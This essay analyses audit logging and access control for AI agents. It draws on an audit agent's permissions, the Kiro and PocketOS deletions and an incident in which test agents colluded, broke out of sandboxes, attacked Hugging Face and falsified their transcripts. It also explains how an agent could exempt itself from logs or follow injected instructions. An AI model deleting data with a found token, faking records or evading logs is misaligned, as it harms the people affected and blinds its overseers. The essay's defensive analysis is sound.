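Locked storage preserves only the log entries it receives, so it would hold no record of a deletion that an agent carried out after stopping the program that forwards them.

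A lock also cannot correct a false entry. If a program deletes 230 files but records only 3, the archive will keep the wrong number, and the hash chain will confirm that nobody has changed it. Someone who discovers the error can add a correction, but later readers will have to find both entries. Guarding against entries falsified when they are recorded requires another source of evidence, such as the storage system's own count of deleted files.

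A lock also cannot stop someone from switching off log collection. The archive's administrators might notice if a server stopped sending logs, especially if they expected a regular signal from it. They would be less likely to notice if an agent turned off only the recording of file deletions, because the server's other records would keep arriving. A company therefore needs to control collection settings separately from the archive.

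### The EU's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes some AI systems as high-risk, including some used in hiring and law enforcement. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates.

Article 19, as adopted in 2024 and reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers (the organizations that develop these systems) to retain the logs they control. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers (the organizations that use the systems), according to the privacy association IAPP.

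| Article | Who has the duty | Minimum period | Must the log keeper be separate from the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who must build in logging | The system's lifetime, for the ability to log | No |
| 19 | Providers, for logs under their control | Six months, unless other law provides otherwise | No |
| 26(6) | Deployers, for logs under their control | Six months, unless other law provides otherwise | No |

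None of these provisions requires write-once storage or an outside party with access to the logs. A deployer would break the six-month rule if its agent deleted logs after 30 days, but it could still legally let that agent administer them. AWS's suggested 30 to 90 days for operational logs is also too short for the logs that the Act requires companies to keep.

The Act comes closest to two-person control in its rules for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. It generally requires at least two people to verify a match, and Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify these "natural persons", so an AI agent could not be one of them. But these rules govern decisions about matches and do not stop someone from deleting the log afterwards.

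Most agents that run ordinary company servers will probably fall outside these duties. The Act's high-risk list includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, explains that systems meant solely for functions such as automation or service efficiency are not safety components. An agent that restarts servers and frees disk space would often fall under this exclusion.

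The Omnibus also delayed the logging duties, which had been due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, as the updated *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows. For high-risk AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, such as toys and medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

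Systems already in use by the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their designs change significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An AI agent could lose its exemption if replacing its underlying language model counts as a significant change.

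## A healthcare company's audit agent with authority over audit settings

AWS's advice on agent logs does not specify who should administer them. Saikat Maiti's *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare technology company that gave part of that job to an AI agent. The company ran a fleet of nine agents in production, and an audit agent called Tony checked them for security faults. Tony could run commands on all nine machines, repair the faults it found and manage audit log settings.

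This is a company's account of its own system. Maiti is an executive at Commure, a healthcare technology company, and also founded a security firm. He reports no independent check of the fleet and no attempt to test Tony's limits by attacking it. He describes a 90-day deployment, but the dated steps span only 36 days, from 3 February to 11 March 2026. The case is still useful because he lists Tony's permissions, and Google Cloud's public documentation explains what such permissions allow.

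### The audit of 11 March

The company built its fleet with OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, on virtual machines in Google Cloud. OpenClaw agents can run any command, install software and edit the files containing their own operating instructions. Tony, also an OpenClaw agent, reached the other machines over SSH, a standard way of running commands on a remote computer.

Tony looked for exposed credentials, loose file permissions and differences in security settings between machines. It also checked that each agent had the company's current rules against malicious instructions. The first audit found four high-severity faults on three machines. On one, named Galadriel, .bashrc, a file that the command line runs when it starts, contained 12 credentials, including a GitHub access token and credentials for Amazon's AI model service. Every account on Galadriel could also read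 the file that stored the agent's credentials, and a machine named Boromir had the same file permissions fault. On the third machine, Gandalf, .bashrc contained an Amazon key.

Tony repaired all four faults that day, according to Maiti. Automated procedures removed the credentials from the .bashrc files, saved backups, removed other accounts' access to the readable files and verified the result. Six of the nine machines had nothing above low severity. Some medium-severity findings remained open on Gandalf and Boromir, where credentials were scattered across workspace files.

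The same-day repair is a good result, but it may have been incomplete. Any process on Galadriel could have copied the credentials before Tony removed them, and Maiti does not mention replacing them. A backup of the old .bashrc would also contain all 12 credentials unless the company removed them. A second party checking the repair might have asked about both risks, but Tony apparently found the problem, fixed it and verified the fix. It is also unclear who audited Tony, whose name is not among those of the nine machines.

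### What Google Cloud always records

Maiti describes three limits on Tony: a restricted account, protected credentials and a log that Tony could not change. The log is the strongest limit, but its value depends on what Google Cloud records in it. The *Cloud Audit Logs overview* describes four types of audit log, which differ in how much control customers have over them. The storage periods below come from Google Cloud's guide to log storage.

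| Type | What it records | Can a customer turn it off? | Default storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admin Activity | Changes to the settings of cloud resources, such as creating a server or granting a role | No | 400 days, fixed |
| System Event | Similar changes made by Google's own systems, such as adding servers automatically | No | 400 days, fixed |
| Data Access | Reads of settings, and reads or changes of users' data | Yes, for most services, and it is usually off at first | 30 days, adjustable |
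| Policy Denied | Requests refused because of a security policy | No, but a customer can choose not to store it | 30 days, adjustable |

Admin Activity logs give the company much of the protection that locked storage would. Customers cannot delete the storage area where Google Cloud keeps these logs, or change which entries go there or how long they stay. The company's own administrators have no more power over these entries than Tony does. Google in effect administers the logs, and Tony has no credentials in Google's administrative domain.

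Data Access logs are much weaker evidence. Google leaves most of them off by default because they can be very large, and a customer that turns them on can still exempt particular accounts. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* gives the example of not recording the monitoring operations of internal testing accounts. A scanning agent could also generate a lot of entries, so exempting it might look like a sensible saving. Calls through Google's MCP servers, which let AI agents use its cloud services as tools, also count as Data Access, so a company whose agents work this way has to turn on those logs itself.

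### One permission for access rights and audit settings

The company restricted Tony's account to managing the fleet. According to Maiti, the account could not use the setIamPolicy permission "beyond audit log configuration." This boundary is unclear because Google Cloud uses setIamPolicy for both audit settings and access rights.

A Google Cloud project, which is a container for servers and other resources, has a policy that lists who holds which roles and also stores the Data Access log settings. An account with the setIamPolicy permission can therefore turn off Data Access logs and, unless something else restricts it, give itself more powerful roles. A request to change the policy can include an "update mask" that names the parts to change. This prevents accidents, such as deleting everyone's roles while editing the log settings. The mask does not restrict Tony, because whoever sends the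 request chooses it.

The company could have restricted Tony by attaching a condition to its role. Google Cloud's *Set limits on granting roles* explains how to let an account grant and revoke only the roles on a list. If the account sends a new policy that would change grants of any other role, Google Cloud refuses the request. If Tony's list contained only a harmless viewing role, Tony could not make itself the project's owner.

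A request that changes only audit settings changes no grants, so it should pass this check. Google's instructions do not discuss that case, so a company would need to test it. They warn against listing any role that includes setIamPolicy, since the account could then remove the condition from itself. In *Generosity Under Conditions*, a Google article on restricting administrators, Yankulin applies the same method to a service account that creates resources and deploys software. Maiti does not say whether the company used this method for Tony. If the company's only safeguard was an instruction to use setIamPolicy just for audit settings, Tony could have given itself any role in the project.

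The condition can let an account manage audit settings without managing access rights. A company may also want an access administrator who cannot change audit settings, but conditions on role grants do not appear to provide this. The organization-wide rules in Google Cloud's *Use custom organization policies for allow policies* do not provide it either, since they cover only the roles that a request grants or revokes. Anyone who can change the project's access policy may therefore also be able to change its audit settings.

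In Google Cloud, a company can get some protection by turning on Data Access logs for the whole organization or for a folder, which is a group of projects. An administrator of a single project then can't turn them off. But that administrator can still add accounts to the exemption list, so Tony might have been able to exempt itself while the logs kept running for everyone else.

Google Cloud would record that exemption, because a change to the project's policy creates an Admin Activity entry. Google Cloud advises customers to watch for these entries, partly because they may indicate altered Data Access settings. Someone other than Tony would have to review them. That reviewer could remove the exemption, but could not recover the records that Google Cloud had not written in the meantime.

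### What the file permissions protected

The company also set the permissions on Tony's credential files to 600, which lets only the owning account read or change them. This protects the credentials from other accounts on the machine, although an administrator can usually get around it. It doesn't restrict Tony, which needs the credentials to work, or an attacker who tricks Tony into using them.

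Such a trick could be a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Tony was more exposed to this than an ordinary administrator's script, because its job was to read files that other agents could write. An attacker who took over Galadriel could leave a note in its workspace telling the security scanner to exempt an account from logging. Maiti cites a study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues in which researchers hid instructions in an online document linked from an OpenClaw agent's memory. The agent then tried to shut down other agents.

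The company gave its nine agents written rules for these situations, including one to distrust tool output. Maiti calls these rules the company's most brittle defense because they rely on the model to obey them. OpenClaw also lets an agent edit the file that contains the rules.

Tony's scans for exposed credentials gave it access to credentials besides its own, including the GitHub token on Galadriel. If Tony had used that token, GitHub would probably have attributed the action to Galadriel's agent or to whoever had issued the token. Snowden's reported use of colleagues' credentials raised the same attribution problem.

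### What "cannot modify its own audit trail" covers

Maiti writes that Tony could "observe and remediate fleet security, but cannot modify its own audit trail." That is true of the Admin Activity log, but Tony did much of its work inside servers, which that log does not cover. Google Cloud records a request to create a server because its own systems handle the request. A command that edits a file inside the server runs on the server's operating system, so Google Cloud does not record it.

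Google Cloud's *Monitor OS Login audit logs* describes logs that show who tried to connect to a machine over SSH. Customers cannot disable these logs through the Data Access settings, but the logs cover only machines that use a login service called OS Login, and Maiti does not say whether the fleet did. For a complete picture of activity on a machine, Google Cloud tells customers to export the machine's own log files. Its export tool does not collect the SSH server's log files by default. Those files mainly record connections, so a company that wants a record of every command has to set that up separately.

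The following table applies these rules to some things that Tony might have done.

| Action | Where a record would appear | Could Tony prevent or remove the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Grant an account a new role | Admin Activity log | No |
| Exempt an account from Data Access logging | Admin Activity log | No, but the account's later reads could go unrecorded |
| Read a file in Google's cloud storage | Data Access log, if the company had turned it on | Possibly, by exempting itself first |
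| Connect to Galadriel over SSH | OS Login log, if Galadriel used that service | Not through the audit settings |
| Remove 12 lines from Galadriel's .bashrc | Galadriel's own files, if anything recorded the command | Probably, if it had full administrator rights there |

Tony actually carried out the action in the last row. All four of the high-severity repairs changed files on the machines, so the log that Tony could not modify would not have recorded any of them. At most, it might have shown how Tony got access. Maiti includes centralized logging only in the design that the company planned to move to. In March 2026, any record of Tony's commands may have existed only on machines where Tony could also delete files.

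Maiti's claim therefore covers changes Tony made to cloud resources through Google Cloud's interfaces. Tony could not alter or delete Google's record of those changes during the 400 days Google keeps it. The claim does not cover Tony's commands on the nine machines, its use of GitHub or Amazon credentials, or any reads the company had not chosen to log.

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires mechanisms to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. Maiti says this applies to the logging of agents' actions. He explains where Google recorded Tony's changes but does not name anyone who examined the record. If Tony was also the only regular reader of the security logs, a suspicious change could have stayed in the record for 400 days without a person seeing it.

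### The audit agent paradox

Maiti recognizes much of this problem and calls it the audit agent paradox. An agent needs elevated privileges to audit other agents, which makes it the most valuable target in the fleet. An attacker who took over Tony would gain SSH access to every machine and permission to configure audit logs. Maiti says his limits address the most direct attacks but do not remove this tension.

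Some of the tension was avoidable, because Tony did not need to change audit settings for any of the four repairs it reported. If the company wanted Tony to check that logging was still on, it could have granted the agent getIamPolicy, which allows viewing a project's policy but not changing it. NIST's AU-9(4) control, which separates audit privileges from other privileges, would have required roughly this. Tony would still have been a valuable target because it could change files on nine machines, but an attacker could not have used its account to turn off Data Access logs.

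Maiti suggests three other designs for future work, one of which uses automated scanners that are not agents. This looks feasible for all of Tony's high-severity findings, since an ordinary program can check whether a file's permission code is 600 and search for text that looks like a key. Such a program would not follow instructions left in a workspace file. It would be worse at spotting unfamiliar problems, and as with the NSA's plan to automate its administrators' work, someone would still have to control its code and credentials.

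Another suggestion is to back the audit trail with a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses secret keys without revealing them. The device could sign each checkpoint of a hash chain, so an administrator could not forge the signature on a rewritten log. This would add little protection to the Admin Activity log, which customers already cannot edit, but it could help protect a record of SSH commands. The company would still have to prevent Tony from leaving commands out or using the device to sign a rewritten log.

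The last suggestion is to separate scanning from repair and authorize each independently. Maiti does not work out the details or say who would then manage the audit settings. Neither the scanner nor the repairer needs permission to manage them, so that permission should go to someone else.

### Splitting the Galadriel repair

The 12 credentials on Galadriel show how this split could work. The company could replace Tony with a scanning agent that can only read files and a repair agent that normally has no access to the machines. An engineer who administers neither agent would approve the repairs.

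| Step | Who does it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Report the 12 lines and propose a corrected file | Scanning agent | Read .bashrc on Galadriel |
| Approve the corrected file | Engineer | Read the report |
| Replace the old file with the approved one | Repair agent | Change that file, for 15 minutes |
| Cancel the exposed credentials and issue new ones | Whoever manages each outside service | Manage credentials for that service |
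| Compare the file with the approved version and close the finding | Scanning agent | Read .bashrc again |

The engineer needs to approve the exact contents of the new file. The shell runs whatever .bashrc contains, so a compromised repair agent could remove the 12 credentials and add a command that sends any new credentials to an attacker. A scanner that looked only for credentials would report the file as clean. Comparing the whole file with the approved version would reveal the added command, although it might already have run.

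The scanning agent could still fail to report a fault or leak a credential it has read. The company can reduce the risk of a leak by putting a small fixed program on each machine to report the name and line number of each exposed credential but hide its value. A person could occasionally plant a fake credential to see whether the agent reports it.

The two agents also need separate accounts that neither can modify. If both used Tony's old service account, or if the scanner could add its own SSH key to Galadriel, their powers would not be separate. Using the same model for both would create a different risk, because an instruction hidden in a file might fool both.

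Tony's same-day repairs are the best argument against the split, because a credential stays exposed while the repair agent waits for approval. The company could reduce the delay by approving some repairs in advance. Two of the four high-severity faults needed only a change of file permissions to 600, which is easy to specify and reverse. The engineer would then have had two decisions to make on 11 March, one for each .bashrc file. Those two repairs need more care because an agent may stop working if it loses a credential it uses. The people who manage the credentials could start issuing replacements as soon as the scanner reported the exposure, without waiting for either decision.

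## Amazon's Kiro and PocketOS: agents acting with an engineer's authority

Tony, the healthcare company's audit agent, had its own account, but coding agents often work with the access of the engineer who starts them, plus any credentials they find. Two production failures that came to light in 2026 show the risk. At Amazon, an agent called Kiro reportedly deleted an environment using an engineer's permissions. At PocketOS, a small software company, an agent deleted the live database using a token it found in an unrelated file.

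Both cases test privileged access management, which is how a company controls its most powerful credentials. Neither involved log tampering, but an agent that can delete a database because its credentials are too broad may be able to delete a log too.

### Thirteen hours without Cost Explorer

In December 2025, AWS's Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working for 13 hours in a region in mainland China. The *Financial Times* first reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, these people said that engineers had let Kiro make some changes and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment."

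Amazon published a reply that confirmed the affected service, the month and the single region. The company called the interruption brief, said no customers had inquired about it, and attributed it to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI."

Kiro was using its operator's permissions, which a human error had made wider than expected, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026). Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people before it can push changes. Amazon also told the *Financial Times* that, by default, Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action.

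The published accounts do not fully explain why neither check stopped the deletion. A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody was approving each step. The two sign-offs may also have applied only to the usual release process. If the engineer's role allowed direct deletion of an environment, AWS's systems would have accepted that command from Kiro without a second approval.

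### An AI failure or an access-control error

Amazon can reasonably call this an access-control error, because an engineer with the same role could have given the same command, and a narrower role would have stopped either the engineer or the agent. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the mistake but objected that an agent had made it. The Verge's writer doubted that an engineer would deliberately scrap and rebuild something to make a change, except in dire circumstances.

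Both readings can be true, because the deletion required a role that allowed it and an agent that chose it. Companies often give engineers more access than they need and rely on them not to misuse it. An agent that inherits an engineer's role gets the excess access but may lack the engineer's judgement, so a role that caused no trouble for years can become dangerous when its holder starts using an agent. Engadget reported that Amazon had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, which would have put many engineers' roles in this position. Fixing the roles is the more dependable remedy, but Amazon's explanation understates how much the agent made that fix urgent.

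The *Financial Times* also reported a second outage, linked to Q Developer, a different Amazon AI tool. Amazon replied that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false." An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial was about which part of the company had the problem.

Amazon says it has since added safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access." The Stack questioned whether this covered access for an agent. It is also unclear whether a colleague reviews an engineer's request for access or each use of it. Reviewing the request might have caught the overly broad role. But approving an engineer's access to repair Cost Explorer does not mean approving the deletion of its environment, so only a review of the command itself would have addressed Kiro's choice.

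Amazon's retail business later tried something closer to two-person control. After outages that disrupted customer orders, it announced a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers needed two reviews before deploying changes to 335 critical systems, according to NDTV. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents it had discussed at a review meeting was related to AI and that none involved AWS. It also denied that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The reset thus applied to all changes to those systems, whether a person or an AI had written them.

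### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion of 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post on X the next day. The agent in the code editor Cursor ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where a company tests changes away from its customers, when it hit a credential mismatch.

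The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It looked for an API token, which authorizes requests to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says he had no idea that it could also delete production data. The agent sent Railway one request, which deleted the production database and its volume-level backups within nine seconds.

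The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct newer reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible but inaccurate explanation of why it acted. The request to Railway is much better evidence of what the agent did.

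In its confession, the agent quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. The rule did not literally cover the deletion, because Git is a program for managing versions of code and the agent had sent a request to a hosting provider. A more careful rule might have covered it, but would still have worked only if the model obeyed it. Crane concluded that the service receiving a request has to enforce the limits.

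### What the token could do

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab, gives the company's version of events, which agrees with Crane's on the main points. The agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine. The token had access to everything in the account, and Railway's API accepted the agent's request as it would have accepted one from any deployment script.

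Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", with unlimited powers. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, which customers could restrict further to one environment. He conceded that Railway's token-creation process did not make the right choice obvious.

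PocketOS needed a token that could change domains and do nothing else. A token limited to the staging environment could not have deleted the production volume, but it also could not have managed the domains if those domains belonged to the live service. A project token restricted to production might still have been able to delete the volume. Abdelwahab's list includes finer permissions for outside applications that act on a user's behalf, but he does not describe a domain-only token for a script. Crane's complaint is therefore stronger about limits on operations than about limits on environments.

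Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but the agent used an older API route that deleted PocketOS's volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

### Backups that one request could delete

A backup in the same volume can still help if a faulty update damages the database. It could not help at PocketOS because one credential controlled the volume and everything in it. When the agent deleted the volume, it deleted the backups too.

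A backup gives much less protection when the same credential can delete both it and the database. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 1% chance of losing its database in a given year and a 1% chance of losing the backup. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. But if half of the database's risk comes from misuse of a credential that can also delete the backup, the chance of losing both is about 0.5%, or 1 in 200. A company that assumed the risks were independent would underestimate this risk by a factor of about 50.

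Crane wrote on Sunday that Railway's chief executive had restored the data within 30 minutes of learning of the loss (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway says it keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer sets up backups. Abdelwahab also writes that the deletion made PocketOS's backups "look unavailable" in Railway's interface, so it is unclear which copy Railway restored. Either way, Railway's staff could reach data that the agent had not destroyed with its token.

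PocketOS was lucky to have this protection, which it had not planned on. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still did not know whether Railway could recover anything. An independent backup is much more useful if its owner knows that it exists, how old it is and whom to call.

### Six controls and their administrators

Several familiar controls would have helped in these cases. The table shows what each could have done and who would need to administer it.

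| Control | Kiro | PocketOS | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct agent identity | Could have kept the agent from inheriting the engineer's broad role | Little effect, because the token worked for anyone who held it | Whoever manages accounts and roles |
| Narrow tokens and roles | Would have blocked the deletion if the role excluded it | Would have blocked the deletion if the token covered only domains | The service provider defines the choices; the customer's access administrator picks one |
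| Just-in-time access | Could have prompted a check of the role before the task | Would probably have left only an expired token in the file | Whoever issues credentials |
| Credential proxy | Could have refused a command to delete the environment | Could have kept the token out of the file | Whoever sets the proxy's rules |
| Session recording | Would not have stopped the deletion, but could have shown who approved what | Would not have stopped the deletion, but could have preserved the agent's steps | The log administrator |
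| Delayed deletion | Might have shortened the outage | Would have made the deletion reversible | The provider or the storage administrator |

An agent with a distinct identity has its own account, and someone has to grant it each permission. The agent is then less likely to inherit a role, and the log can record a more accurate name. Not all companies do this. In the survey reported in Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, IT leaders described limiting an agent to the permissions of the user who launched it, even though an employee may have accumulated permissions over years.

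If PocketOS had used just-in-time access, Crane would have requested a token when he wanted to change a domain, stating the task and how long it would take. The issuer would have checked the request and supplied a token that expired when the time was up. An agent that found a copy in a file weeks later could not have used it.

A short-lived credential can still do damage before it expires. The deletion took nine seconds, well within the life of a 15-minute token. Just-in-time access therefore needs narrow permissions too. The issuer also has to end the agent's session. Help Net Security notes that some organizations can revoke a credential immediately but take longer to close an open session.

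In a survey by Delinea (2026), 42% of IT and security leaders said that their organizations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Delinea sells software for managing this kind of access and has an interest in the answer. It surveyed 2,254 leaders at organizations that use AI and have at least 500 employees, so the figure does not cover companies as small as PocketOS. An earlier survey by Delinea (2026) found that 59% of organizations lacked viable alternatives to permanent privileged access for agents and other automated accounts. Both figures are based on what managers believe about their systems, and nobody checked their answers against the systems themselves.

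### Keeping the token away from the agent

Even a temporary token can leak if the agent sees it. A company can avoid this with a credential vault, which stores credentials and controls their release, and a proxy, which makes requests on the agent's behalf. To add a domain, the agent would send a request to the proxy under its own identity. The proxy would check that the agent may add domains, get the token from the vault, attach it to the request and forward the request to Railway. The agent would receive the result but never the token. The proxy would reject any request from the agent to delete a volume.

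This works only if the agent has no way around the proxy. Even with a proxy, PocketOS could have lost its database if an old token had remained in a file, because Railway would have accepted a direct request made with it. The company would have had to find and cancel its old tokens first. It could also have blocked the agent's machine from contacting Railway except through the proxy.

Railway now promotes a similar arrangement. After the user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects to share, agents can connect to Railway's remote MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools. The tokens are short-lived, and the user does not have to store them on disk. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed tools make it impossible for an agent "to go rogue" is too strong, because an agent could still misuse one of the tools, or find an old token and call the API directly, as the PocketOS agent did.

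A proxy is also a good place for session recording because it has access to the agent's identity, each request and the response. But it would miss any request that bypassed it, and the agent might have access to a recording on the engineer's machine. Railway's own record of API requests would have been better evidence of this deletion, since PocketOS's agent did not administer Railway. That record might still have identified only the token, not the agent that used it. Recordings should leave out the tokens themselves, or anyone who reads the log could use them.

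Recording mainly helps after the damage is done, and often long after. In the September survey, Delinea found that 55% of organizations took at least a day to notice when an agent acted outside its scope. Only 36% of IT leaders said they could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data to the person who had authorized it. At PocketOS, a reviewer who checked the recording every hour would have been too late to prevent the deletion, but could have told Railway what to restore.

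Delayed deletion gives people time to use that information. A 48-hour delay would have been more than enough for Crane, who contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. It might not be enough for logs, because customers wouldn't notice they were missing. If an agent deleted an old log archive on a Friday afternoon, the deletion would become permanent on Sunday. The storage system would need to alert someone who could cancel the deletion, and the agent must not be able to skip the delay or silence the alert.

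### When the agents run the vault

If PocketOS had kept its Railway tokens in a vault and let the agent request only domain changes through a proxy, the agent would still have hit the credential mismatch on 24 April. But it would have found no token on the disk, and the proxy would have refused to delete the volume. The agent would then have had to find a safer fix or ask someone for help.

Suppose PocketOS also puts its agents in charge of the vault. Their job includes fixing credential mismatches, and a normal fix is to issue a new credential. In making such a fix, an agent could give itself a token that can delete volumes. It could also mistake a rejected deletion request for a missing permission and add volume deletion to the proxy's list of allowed requests. It could do both without stealing a password or intending to evade the controls.

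The other controls weaken in similar ways. An agent that manages accounts can create a second identity, and one that sets expiry times can extend them when overnight jobs keep failing. If it also manages the recordings, it can turn them off when they fill a disk. A deletion delay would still work if Railway enforced it and no customer credential could cancel it. But if the vault held a credential that could cancel the delay, the agent could remove that control too.

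Removing the agent's administrator account in the vault is not enough if the agent still administers the server the vault runs on. A vault normally encrypts its stored credentials but has to decrypt them for use, so a server administrator may be able to read them from memory or replace the vault's software. The agent could also pose as an approved user if it ran the login system the vault relies on. An auditor who checked only the vault's list of administrators would miss both routes.

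Many organizations do not continuously monitor for such combinations. In Delinea's (2026) survey of 1,000 senior finance and finance technology leaders, only 46% continuously monitored the access that people and software had built up across applications. The survey concerned business applications, and Delinea also sells tools for this monitoring, so the result is only a rough guide to how companies manage vaults.

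Keeping all the records in one place can make the problem worse. In Biometric Update's *Pressure to adopt AI has led to critical security gaps for enterprises*, Nancy Wang of 1Password, which sells credential management software, recommends a single audit trail for credentials issued, tools used and data accessed. This would help an investigator trace a deletion to the token that allowed it. But an agent that administered both the vault and the trail could issue itself a token and then delete the record, so the trail should be kept in a separate archive.

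The vault, its server and its login system need administrators outside the group of agents that use the credentials. A large company could give this work to its security team. A company the size of PocketOS might pay an outside provider to run the vault and let only the founder, Crane, change its rules. The agents would have to wait for Crane whenever they needed a new permission, and the company would need emergency "break-glass" access in case he was unavailable or the vault failed.

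## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: which records could be trusted

The AI agent at PocketOS deleted a database but did not alter the record of the deletion. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI tried to falsify the records of their own work, and some succeeded on a small scale.

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that were supposed to isolate them from each other and the internet. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. About 1,200 agents began leaving each other messages in Artifactory, a software package service that OpenAI hosted for them, and worked together to find ways to cheat. They also reached the internet through Artifactory. From 11 to 13 July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts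 AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced this the next day.

These figures come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes the findings of an outside investigation that OpenAI allowed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

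Investigators had to work out what happened from records that the agents might have altered. The table compares the main records and splits Hugging Face's evidence in two because it came from two places.

| Record | Who administered it | Could the agents reach what produced it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' transcripts | OpenAI | Yes |
| Agents' message board | OpenAI ran Artifactory; the agents wrote the messages | Yes, and they gained administrator access to Artifactory |
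| Logs on an outside machine that the agents had taken over | The agents, in practice | Yes |
| Hugging Face's platform logs | Hugging Face | Possibly in part, since they controlled at least one of its servers |

### Falsified commands

Each transcript contains one agent's reasoning, its commands and the results. The agents expected an automated scorer to read the transcripts. They had worked out how to calculate the "flags" that served as proof of a successful exploit. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed the scorer would disqualify any agent whose transcript showed it had obtained a flag this way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed. They had a reason to falsify the transcripts only because they expected a review. Agents at an ordinary company could have the same motive if they expect a log review to affect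 how the company judges their work.

Some agents found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). Every case they saw was a small, obvious test. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

The 7% figure is probably too low for these transcripts, because the automated search behind it missed several cases. But it would be too high for OpenAI's agents in general, because OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for agents that showed signs of taking part in the intrusion or used the message board, where agents shared the method. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset clearly expressed interest in tampering, more than succeeded at it.

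The falsified transcripts were still useful evidence. They recorded the steps an agent had to take before it could hide a command. The agents also made little attempt to falsify their reasoning, so a reader could find an agent's plan to fake a command even where the recorded command was false. The investigators looked for larger or subtler falsifications and found none, though they acknowledge that they could have missed well-made ones.

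OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. But the investigators found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and they guessed that a scoring model would have used similar transcripts. OpenAI may have been referring to a separate log or to attempts in other runs, but neither report explains the discrepancy. The investigators' account is better evidence about the transcripts they examined because it includes a count and an example.

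### Stored entries and the point of recording

Many of the agents wanted to change earlier transcript entries as well as falsify new commands, because their transcripts already showed that they had seen a calculated flag, which they called being "poisoned". Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent had changed earlier entries by 13 July, the last day they covered. Agents could edit or delete log files inside their own sandboxes, and some tried this, but those files were not the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators.

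The investigators could not rule out that an agent had succeeded, because it might also have erased the evidence. Many transcripts had gaps, partly because the agents' environments sometimes reset and lost the record of recent activity. Some agents tried to cause a reset to erase that record, apparently without success. Agents also gained more access to OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

Keeping transcripts outside the sandboxes therefore seems to have protected what OpenAI had already stored, but new entries could still be false because the agents could reach the component that produced them. If the agent in the full-disk example had had the same access on 12 April, its log might have shown a harmless check of free space when the command that ran had cut log retention to 30 days. Write-once storage would have kept the false entry, so the company would also have needed the storage system's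 own record of the command.

This approach works best when an agent's command goes to another system. If the command affects only the machine where the agent runs, no other system receives it. The company could put a recorder in the software surrounding the sandbox, but on 9 July OpenAI's agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. The recorder would have had to run outside that virtual machine, on a system with different credentials.

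METR had earlier catalogued 44 incidents involving AI agents, none of which involved an agent effectively disabling monitors or erasing evidence. The July incident involved falsified commands, but still no known erasure. This is only weakly reassuring, because a catalogue can include only incidents that somebody noticed, and an agent that erased the evidence well is the least likely to be included. The investigators have a better argument about July. They reason that agents would have made some attempts of intermediate quality between crude tests and tampering that concealed itself, but the investigators saw none.

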